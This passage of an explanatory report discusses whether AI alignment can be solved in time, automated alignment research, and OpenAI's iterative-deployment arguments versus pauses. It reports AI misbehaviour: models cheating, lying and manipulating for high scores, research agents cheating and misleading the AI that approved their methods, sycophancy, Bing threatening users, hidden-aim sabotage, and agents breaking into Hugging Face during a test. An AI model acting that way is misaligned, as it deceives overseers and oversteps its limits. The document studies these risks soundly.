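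Paul Christiano, who co-invented that method, reached a very different conclusion in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he spoke for himself. He argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He called the available fixes "promising but partial".

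He thinks the Hugging Face incident developed almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take complete control. His argument about how far the same behaviour could escalate depends on whether an AI seeking a high score would come to see human control as an obstacle, and the incident does not show that it would.

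Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes they will be more careful, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government responses. He stresses that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply a number, and that other people might say 10% or 90%. His estimate is therefore no more measurable than Dalrymple's. The two estimates differ in what they count, and Christiano considers a takeover a catastrophe even if nobody dies, because it would end human self-government. He thinks developers should probably slow down now.

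### From today's models to stronger ones

How strongly today's good behaviour suggests that current alignment methods will keep working depends on how likely that behaviour would be if the methods were going to fail later. Suppose someone starts out thinking the methods are equally likely to hold or fail as AI becomes more capable, and gives today's models a 95% chance of behaving well if the methods will hold. If the models would also have an 80% chance of behaving well now if the methods will fail later, seeing them behave well should raise that person's confidence that the methods will hold from 50% to only 54%. If that chance is 20% instead, their confidence should rise to 83%.

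Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso would choose something closer to the 20%, because they expect bad values to show early. Dalrymple thinks a model's misalignment will show across many kinds of behaviour, as o3's did. Garriga-Alonso points out that today's models are not capable enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, so if they were inclined to scheme, people should have seen it by now.

Others would expect much the same good behaviour from any model that has nothing to gain by misbehaving. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is sympathetic to the optimists but concedes that people can trust current models mostly because the models could not seize power if they tried. That protection could disappear faster than the gradual change so far suggests. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, Gabriel Alfour asks Dalrymple to imagine that today's agents were able to persuade nine people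 in ten to do almost anything within five minutes. Dalrymple puts the chance that this would give them a decisive advantage at 20–60%.

Today's developers can also still understand most of what their models produce, and use that understanding to write training data and check results. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once models do work that people cannot follow, he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way, and he considers alignment at that level unsolved. In 2025 his team spent much of its research on supervising difficult tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. He hopes that AI systems at about human level, whose work people can still read, will solve the problem before it becomes urgent.

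In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", but he told Transformer that the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, is more pessimistic. He cannot see how the chance of extinction could be below 25% on the current path, and thinks that unless developers start taking the problem far more seriously, they could solve alignment in time only by luck.

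*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* comes closest to answering this question. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, largely because of how language models work and the progress researchers have made in aligning them. The paper estimates that the job is 10–20% done, a rough guess based on the years of work required. At the current rate, the author does not expect researchers to finish before superintelligent AI arrives, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying more time.

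## Can AI systems do the alignment research?

If human researchers are unlikely to align superintelligent AI before it arrives, they might get AI to do much of the work. According to figures in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, only about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. An AI system as good as one of these researchers could run as thousands of copies, day and night. Someone who expects this to work can be confident about alignment while thinking today's methods are inadequate.

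### The plan

Developers would build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher and check that they could trust it. They would then run many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems, which would in turn help to align their successors.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith, makes the most detailed case for using AI to do alignment research. Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) to mean an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. If people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also do it with an alignment MVP's help, and that help might let them succeed even if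 they couldn't do it alone.

Developers must be able to trust the first AI system that does alignment research before they have others to help check it. To address this, OpenAI's version of the plan would use AI systems to help people judge work that was too difficult for them to judge alone, and to search a model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. OpenAI would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them.

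### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced this plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The company believed that superintelligence could arrive that decade and admitted that it had no way of controlling it. It gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems. To succeed, the team would have to convince the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problems were solved. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said that success was not guaranteed.

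OpenAI also promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One person familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

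The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the problems began, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

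The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. The team's end is therefore weak evidence about whether the plan can work, though it does show that a company may believe AI could solve alignment and still use its chips for other things. Carlsmith considers a lack of time, money or computing power one of the most serious ways the plan could fail.

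Leike still has a similar goal at Anthropic. Transformer quotes him as hoping to build a model "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well".

### How much of the work AI does already

AI companies already use their models to write code for alignment experiments, run them and plot the results. Models also monitor other models' written reasoning and look for misuse. Transformer places this work at the lowest of four levels of automation described by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At that level, people write the overall procedure and AI carries out some of the tasks. Researchers may eventually need AI to run the whole process, from thinking of an idea to completing the study.

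Irving also wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) with three colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute. The paper describes how people's role would change as alignment research is automated. In the early stages, people would set the goals and decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Later, AI would invent new lines of research and new ways of measuring progress, and would increasingly write the safety assessments as well. People would then act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

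### Agents that improved a score

In August 2026, Anthropic published the best evidence that AI can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model ten well-known failures to fix in small, publicly available models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests).

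Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, and could build on the other agents' findings. The rules forbade agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using the test questions.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

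(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

If a model was honest 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which falls sharply if a method does badly on even one test. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 5% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 34%, while the ordinary average is 62%. A method was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

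The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, models trained with their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw, so the methods probably did more than teach models to pass particular tests. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents did not always eliminate a failure. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, they closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

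Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. If all the methods were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas for each failure, would be about one standard deviation above it. Chen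 and colleagues also note that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that audit, so the result may overstate how well its methods would work elsewhere.

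### Agents that had to choose what to measure

The agents in Anthropic's study could improve a score because people had already decided what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents that had to decide this for themselves. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public, so that agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it has seen before.

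An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agent's papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except one software bug. They were much worse at judging research. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer in the set-up never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of looking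 for a better approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A further run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers and newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.

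The main experiments in both studies used Opus 4.8, so the results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. Anyone who expects AI to solve alignment soon must therefore think that most of the remaining work can be scored, or that AI will quickly get better at judging research. The first assumption seems doubtful, since Leike's team at Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks without clear right answers.

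### Who checks the research?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge. One such task is interpreting tests. Researchers can't safely give a superintelligent AI the chance to seize power to see whether it would, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.

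Somebody also has to combine the results, which is hard when several tests may share a flaw. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing. A safe model always passes each of three tests, and a dangerous one has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all three has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If a shared flaw makes a dangerous model pass either all three or none, the chance is 1 in 11.

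Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Copies of the same model may share blind spots. Training a model to produce work that people approve of removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make errors that a person would not think to look for, such as putting "scheming test" in a file name and so revealing to a model that it is being tested.

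Anthropic's study shows how hard it is to know whether the checking has worked. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI system that had to approve their methods. None of those eight ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. However, Opus 4.8 did both the research and much of the checking, so the 2.4% may leave out cheating that the model failed to recognise in copies of itself.

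AI systems can also get research wrong without cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. But one agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A specialist could easily spot that mistake, but specialists may miss many others if AIs produce thousands of papers on systems that no person fully understands.

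Mistakes could then pass to later generations, because each generation of AI would supply evidence that the next was safe. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%. After one serious mistake, a misaligned AI might be assessing its own successors. Transformer gives the hypothetical example of an instruction such as "check your work carefully" gradually turning into "make your work look carefully checked".

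Carlsmith takes these problems seriously but thinks they may be solvable. He expects people to be able to judge much of alignment research by experiment, as they do in physics and biology. AI could do an enormous amount of this experimental work, and people could use the results to get better at judging the rest. For example, researchers could study how models trained on easy tasks behave on harder ones that people can still check. The results might help them predict how a model will behave on tasks that nobody can check.

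Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. Scientists usually correct their errors by trying again, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith had argued earlier that people can sometimes predict the result of a test they can't safely run. For example, he can be confident, before handing his acquaintance Bob a knife, that Bob won't stab him. But that confidence depends on Bob's past behaviour being genuine, and an AI with hidden aims might behave well only until it could act on them.

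Such an AI might also sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that current models do this. If the first AIs capable of doing the research resemble current models, they may not either. Otherwise, developers would have to detect the problem and train it away. As a last resort, they could use untrusted AI only for research that people can check very thoroughly, but Carlsmith finds that option frightening.

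### Capability research speeds up too

AI that can do alignment research can probably also help build more powerful AI. In the earlier arrival model, with illustrative rates of 0.2 a year for a solution and 0.3 for dangerous capability, the solution came first 40% of the time. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, the chance that the solution comes first remains 40%, but the average wait for whichever comes first falls from two years to about five months. If capability research becomes five times faster and alignment research only twice as fast, the chance falls to 21%. If those speedups are reversed, it rises to 63%.

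There are reasons to expect capability research to gain more from AI than alignment research does. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that companies can measure capability by easy standards, such as revenue, and can usually recover from a failed attempt. Alignment depends more on human judgement, and a failure may be permanent. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but that more serious failures may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days.

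Carlsmith replies that evaluation problems will slow capability research too, and companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve them. He accepts that the solutions may come too late for alignment, or may not help with its hardest questions.

Some people also object to advancing AI so that it can do better alignment research. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who thinks misaligned AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should demand overwhelming evidence before speeding up its development. Money and prestige already encourage people to find reasons for going faster, so a merely plausible reason isn't enough. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers add little to the vast effort companies already put into capabilities. Conjecture had rejected a similar defence, arguing that many small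 contributions would quickly add up. Carlsmith's stronger point is that people can use AI for alignment as soon as it is good enough, without trying to make it arrive sooner.

### Halting so that AI can catch up

The most detailed proposal to combine automated alignment research with a halt is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they will do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

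Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, explained it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the mid-2030s, countries would stop at AI that outperforms top human experts but is not yet superintelligent. They would first have to make these systems honest and cooperative, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another. They would then put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If the AIs didn't solve alignment, the halt could continue indefinitely.

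To make the agreement enforceable, companies would have to publish their research, and each country could verify what the other was doing. If the agreement collapsed, countries would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it, so that they could not race faster than before.

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to do the alignment research. A billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people might do it in a few years. He does not think anyone could do it in three months, even with expert AI help. Models may hide their failures, and developers may have to stop several times and train new models from the beginning.

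A simple calculation supports his doubts about very fast progress. Suppose that solving alignment takes nine years of thinking, plus one year of training runs and observation that can't be sped up. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the nine years shrink to about five weeks, but the project still takes about 13 months.

In the arrival model, the proposal amounts to letting AI speed up alignment research while governments hold back capability research. If solutions arrive at a rate of 1 a year and dangerous capability at 0.1 a year, the solution comes first 91% of the time. That result depends on trusting the AI systems that people are supposed to use for alignment research during the halt. A halt gives people more time to check those systems but does not provide a method for checking them.

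Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries follow the plan. He and his colleagues think there is only a 5–20% chance that countries will adopt it or something like it. On the current course, he expects that developers will not solve alignment in time. Semafor reported criticism of the plan from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

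### What developers and officials conclude

One objection to a pause is that it is pointless because AI will do the alignment research, or harmful because it delays the AI that would do it. This objection is reasonable against a long pause while AI is still a poor researcher, but weak against a pause after AI has become a good one, since a pause is worth more when researchers can make use of the time.

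Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research partly because he doubts the world will manage a long global pause. But he says holding back capabilities would remain "extremely important" even if the automation succeeded, because rushing the research while AI rapidly improved itself would be very dangerous. He also concedes that companies could use the promise of automated research as an excuse for reckless development, or become complacent. He thinks people should counter that misuse without giving up on the research.

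OpenAI's 2023 announcement called for both technical work and new institutions to govern AI, and it did not claim that its plan made a pause unnecessary. Critics still saw the plan as a choice to keep building AI. Later that month, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied in an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

Anthropic's study concludes that automated work on well-understood failures may soon be practical, but does not use that as an argument about regulation. The following month, Amodei called for pacing. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects companies to hand safety work to AI because they fear that people will otherwise be "left in the dust". He also co-wrote *AI 2040*, so he wants governments to slow the race that would force companies to do this.

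Officials' conclusions are less clear. Bowkis and colleagues work for a government body, but their paper is about how to make AI systems reliable as researchers, and it does not give a government's reasons for accepting or rejecting a rule. According to 80,000 Hours, US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That does not show what he thinks AI systems could do, as researchers, to prevent either outcome.

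## Does safety have to be learned by releasing systems?

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that developers cannot learn everything about safety in the laboratory, so they have to release systems to learn the rest. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system to a limited group of people, watches how they use it and how it fails, corrects the failures, and then releases it more widely. The developer uses the lessons to build a more capable system and repeats the process. If safety depends on this process, a pause may keep the danger from growing but also keep people from learning about it.

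Starting with a small release can limit the harm from faults that testing misses. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If the developer then admits enough users for a million conversations a day, it will happen about once a day. If the developer takes ten days to notice and correct the fault, the chatbot will give dangerous advice about ten times, compared with about 1,000 times in a release 100 times as large.

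In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its systems, so it released them, with safeguards, to gradually larger groups. It offered its most capable models only through its own services, where it could monitor and act against misuse.

### How OpenAI made the case

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argued that people would cope better with a gradual than a sudden transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It also argued that the right decisions would depend on the path the technology took, and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. OpenAI therefore preferred "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to planning everything in advance.

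OpenAI rejected only a permanent halt in that statement, calling it neither possible nor desirable. It expected that developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures". It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted.

Altman argued for gradual release at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman replied that a big part of the reason for releasing systems was to give people and institutions time to understand them while they were still weak. He did not think that building a very powerful system "in secret and then dropping it on the world all at once" would go well. He said gradual contact with the world was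 the only way he had seen a technology of this magnitude reach a very good outcome.

The contrast with secrecy is a good argument against a developer that keeps training stronger systems but releases nothing. It does not apply to the pause letter of two months earlier, whose signatories wanted laboratories to stop training such systems, because a laboratory that has stopped has no new system to release suddenly. It would apply again if some laboratories secretly kept training during a pause, or if chips and ideas accumulated during the pause and made the first system afterwards a much bigger jump.

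Altman gave a different reason when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause for six months. He said he was not sure what developers would do when the six months were over. Rather than "a calendar-clock pause", he preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet. He also expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to pause, but he thought that time had not come.

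At the same hearing Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable systems, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. He evidently thought developers could practise iterative deployment under binding rules. Two years later, in May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. The senators had asked how such approval would affect America's position in the AI race, so his answer is a better example of the argument about competition than of the argument for learning by release.

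OpenAI made its most general case against holding systems back in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company described two ways AI could progress. In a "discontinuous" world, AI suddenly goes from solving toy problems to changing the world, and developers can practise for that moment only by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to justify. In a "continuous" world, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, so developers learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one. OpenAI now believed that progress was continuous, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" as a result.

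### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of discontinuous thinking was GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had published a small version in February 2019 and progressively larger ones until November. Brundage argued that this was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder.

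If Brundage's account of GPT-2 is right, iterative deployment includes withholding the strongest version of a system until experience with weaker versions is reassuring. OpenAI's account makes such withholding look like a mistake that iterative deployment has corrected. Brundage also worried that OpenAI was placing the burden of proof on people who wanted to wait.

The fact that GPT-2 did little harm does not show that OpenAI was too cautious with it. If a company takes precautions against 20 separate dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, then on average 19 of the precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, yet all 20 may have been worth taking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, warned in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* against concluding that OpenAI had been foolish without understanding exactly why its decision was a mistake.

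Mowshowitz's larger objection is that precautions that work on one model may fail on the next. AI is improving exponentially, so a developer that responds only to effects it can already observe will respond too late. For example, if AI capabilities double every four months and a company needs eight months to turn experience into safeguards, those safeguards will suit systems a quarter as capable as the ones it is releasing. OpenAI accepted part of this objection when it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

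Progress can also be continuous and still be very fast. A developer needs time to learn between systems, and small steps do not provide it if they come too quickly. In 2023 OpenAI itself expected the final stages of the transition to happen "pretty quickly". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, called OpenAI's message about the expected pace confusing. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* also objected that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, and argued that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

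### Three claims that people often merge

Defenders of iterative deployment often argue that society needs time to adapt to AI, that misuse shows up only when people use a system, and that alignment researchers need the strongest models. These claims do not all count against the same kind of pause.

There is some evidence that releasing AI helps society adapt. Hawley said at the May 2023 hearing that senators could not have held it a year earlier, because the public had barely heard of the technology then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. Altman testified that iterative deployment had brought people into the discussion more effectively by letting them use the tools themselves. But the release had also prompted senators to start work on regulation, and OpenAI had said that gradual release allows time to put regulation in place, among other things. Someone who uses this claim to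 oppose regulation is therefore rejecting one of the original reasons for gradual release.

Adapting also takes time between releases. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* said that a company that really followed this reasoning would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could, and then release the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and released GPT-4 in March. A pause is one way to give society and researchers that time.

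The claim about misuse is strongest where outsiders build something that a developer did not foresee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets a model use the internet and work with computer code. He said that OpenAI's release of plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, had led someone to build Auto-GPT within weeks. He concluded that an outside agency should check such products for cybersecurity problems before a company releases them.

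Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and have the power to recall them. He took the regulation of medicines as a model. A drug company tests a medicine on a small group of people, then on larger ones, and a regulator decides whether it can be sold. Drug companies learn by gradual release, but they do not decide alone when to move to the next stage. The same arrangement for AI would let developers discover misuse in small trials before they asked to release a system widely.

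Developers would also keep learning about misuse during a halt to training, because people would still be misusing the systems already available. They would learn nothing about the misuse of stronger systems, but nobody would be misusing those yet.

The claim about alignment research is the one that most directly opposes a halt to training.

| Claim | Halt to training stronger systems | Halt to releases while training continues | Staged release with outside approval |
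|---|---|---|---|
| Society needs time to adapt | Supports it, unless a sudden jump follows | Opposes it, because the next release would be a bigger jump | Compatible |
| Misuse shows up only in use | Mostly compatible, because existing systems stay in use | Opposes it | Compatible, if developers may run small trials |
| Alignment research needs the strongest models | Opposes it, more strongly the longer it lasts | Compatible, if researchers have access | Compatible |

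### Would a pause make alignment research worse?

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would hold back alignment research. Researchers improve alignment methods by trying them on models and seeing what fails, and a method that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one. Before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, so they relied largely on theory, philosophical argument and small experiments. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little, and she treats those years as evidence of what alignment research would be like during a pause. OpenAI had made a similar point in February 2023, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

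Some flaws also became clear only after a model's release. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in long conversations and told a journalist that it loved him. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it to everyone. It later explained that it had no release test for sycophancy and that the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it. These failures gave researchers examples of misaligned behaviour that nobody had designed as a test.

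Belrose's historical comparison is weaker than it looks because alignment researchers before 2020 were few, had little money and did not know what kind of AI companies would eventually build. If governments had halted training in 2023, researchers would still have had GPT-4. Nobody has run a fair test, which would compare research done with existing models during a pause with research done as stronger models became available.

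How much a pause would harm safety research depends on how many important questions researchers can still answer with the models they have. They do not seem close to running out of such questions, given how little progress Leike's team made in 2025 on supervising tasks without clear right answers. The harm would probably grow over several years, because some failures may appear only in stronger models. In the arrival model, Belrose's claim matters most if a slowdown holds back safety research at least as much as it holds back capability research. Six months without a stronger model seems unlikely to do that, but a ten-year freeze might.

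Researchers can also study a strong model that has not been released. In the months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, OpenAI brought in outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. According to Altman's written testimony, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for content that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI made this improvement before releasing GPT-4, although it had released ChatGPT during those months and could learn from its users.

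Marcus had signed the pause letter, but he told Hawley that he would focus on halting deployment until developers had good safety cases, meaning structured evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. He was not sure that GPT-5's training needed to stop. He also wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release. His proposal would avoid most of Belrose's objection, because researchers could still work on the strongest models.

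Commercial release does help research in one way, by letting far more people look for flaws. A company can refuse access to an unreleased model, or grant it only to researchers it expects to be friendly. A government that halted releases could address this by requiring companies to give qualified outsiders access.

### When feedback comes too late

Learning from release works only if somebody notices a failure, people can recover from it, and the developer acts on it before releasing the next system. In the invented example, one conversation in a million contained dangerous advice. Suppose users recognise and report one in 100 of these cases. With a million conversations a day, the developer would wait an average of 100 days for the first report. If it released its next system after 60 days, the chance that it would have received a report by then is about 45%.

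Flattery is fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. Even so, some of its expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company released it because its measurements looked good. Having more users would not have helped OpenAI act on a warning it already had.

Other failures would be much harder to learn from. An AI with hidden aims might give users no sign of them, and the first successful use of AI to make a biological weapon could kill many people before a developer fixed the problem. A company cannot recall a model once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that the dangers of releasing a model could outweigh the benefits. In such cases the company would probably test models in secure settings, and might restrict them to trusted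 users or release only tools developed by the AI. It hopes to keep learning from experience this way, with far fewer people involved.

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before public release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. Developers therefore take risks as soon as they run a powerful model themselves, before any customer uses it. Withholding the model from the public does not remove those risks, and a law that applies only to public releases would not address them.

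OpenAI has also described incidents with a model built for long tasks, which it was using internally. It paused that use, rebuilt its safety system, and began to monitor where a whole series of actions was leading as well as whether each action was allowed. It also turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests behaved more safely once deployed.

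This is good evidence that developers can learn from real use, because the failures led to tests that predicted later behaviour. OpenAI thinks such tests should resemble the model's real tasks, including in length, which is difficult to arrange without observing real work. But the failures came from OpenAI's internal use, and the company stopped using the model while it corrected them. In this case, iterative deployment did not require a public release or uninterrupted progress.

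### Altman on pacing

OpenAI continued to describe its approach as learning by experience. Altman published the company's new principles in April 2026, and TechRadar quoted one of them in the headline of *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’*.

Altman changed his emphasis after the Hugging Face incident. On the podcast Invest Like the Best on 28 July, he called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". He concluded, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. He wanted to give society time to protect itself against AI's new capabilities. According to NTV's *OpenAI CEO’su uyardı* (2026), he did not want a slowdown to look like collusion between the leading laboratories or an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

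Employees of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown at about the same time. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* listed Altman among the AI leaders who supported pacing development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a petition asking the US government to support international work on technical safeguards and on ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary.

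Samaa TV called Altman's remark a notable departure from his criticism of the 2023 pause letter. It departed less from OpenAI's February 2023 statement that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if developers did not need the time to solve alignment. In 2026 Altman said developers might have to slow down because of society's need to adapt, which he had also used in 2023 to explain why OpenAI released systems early.

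Altman still supports the idea of gradual adaptation. "Society and the model will evolve together," he said in an August interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), arguing that people in general should direct the technology, rather than a few companies. In September he said that a greater focus on safety would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI also came to favour an international body that could slow AI development.

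Altman went further on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, when he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said the limits could rise as people became more capable and confidence in safety measures grew, but he still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

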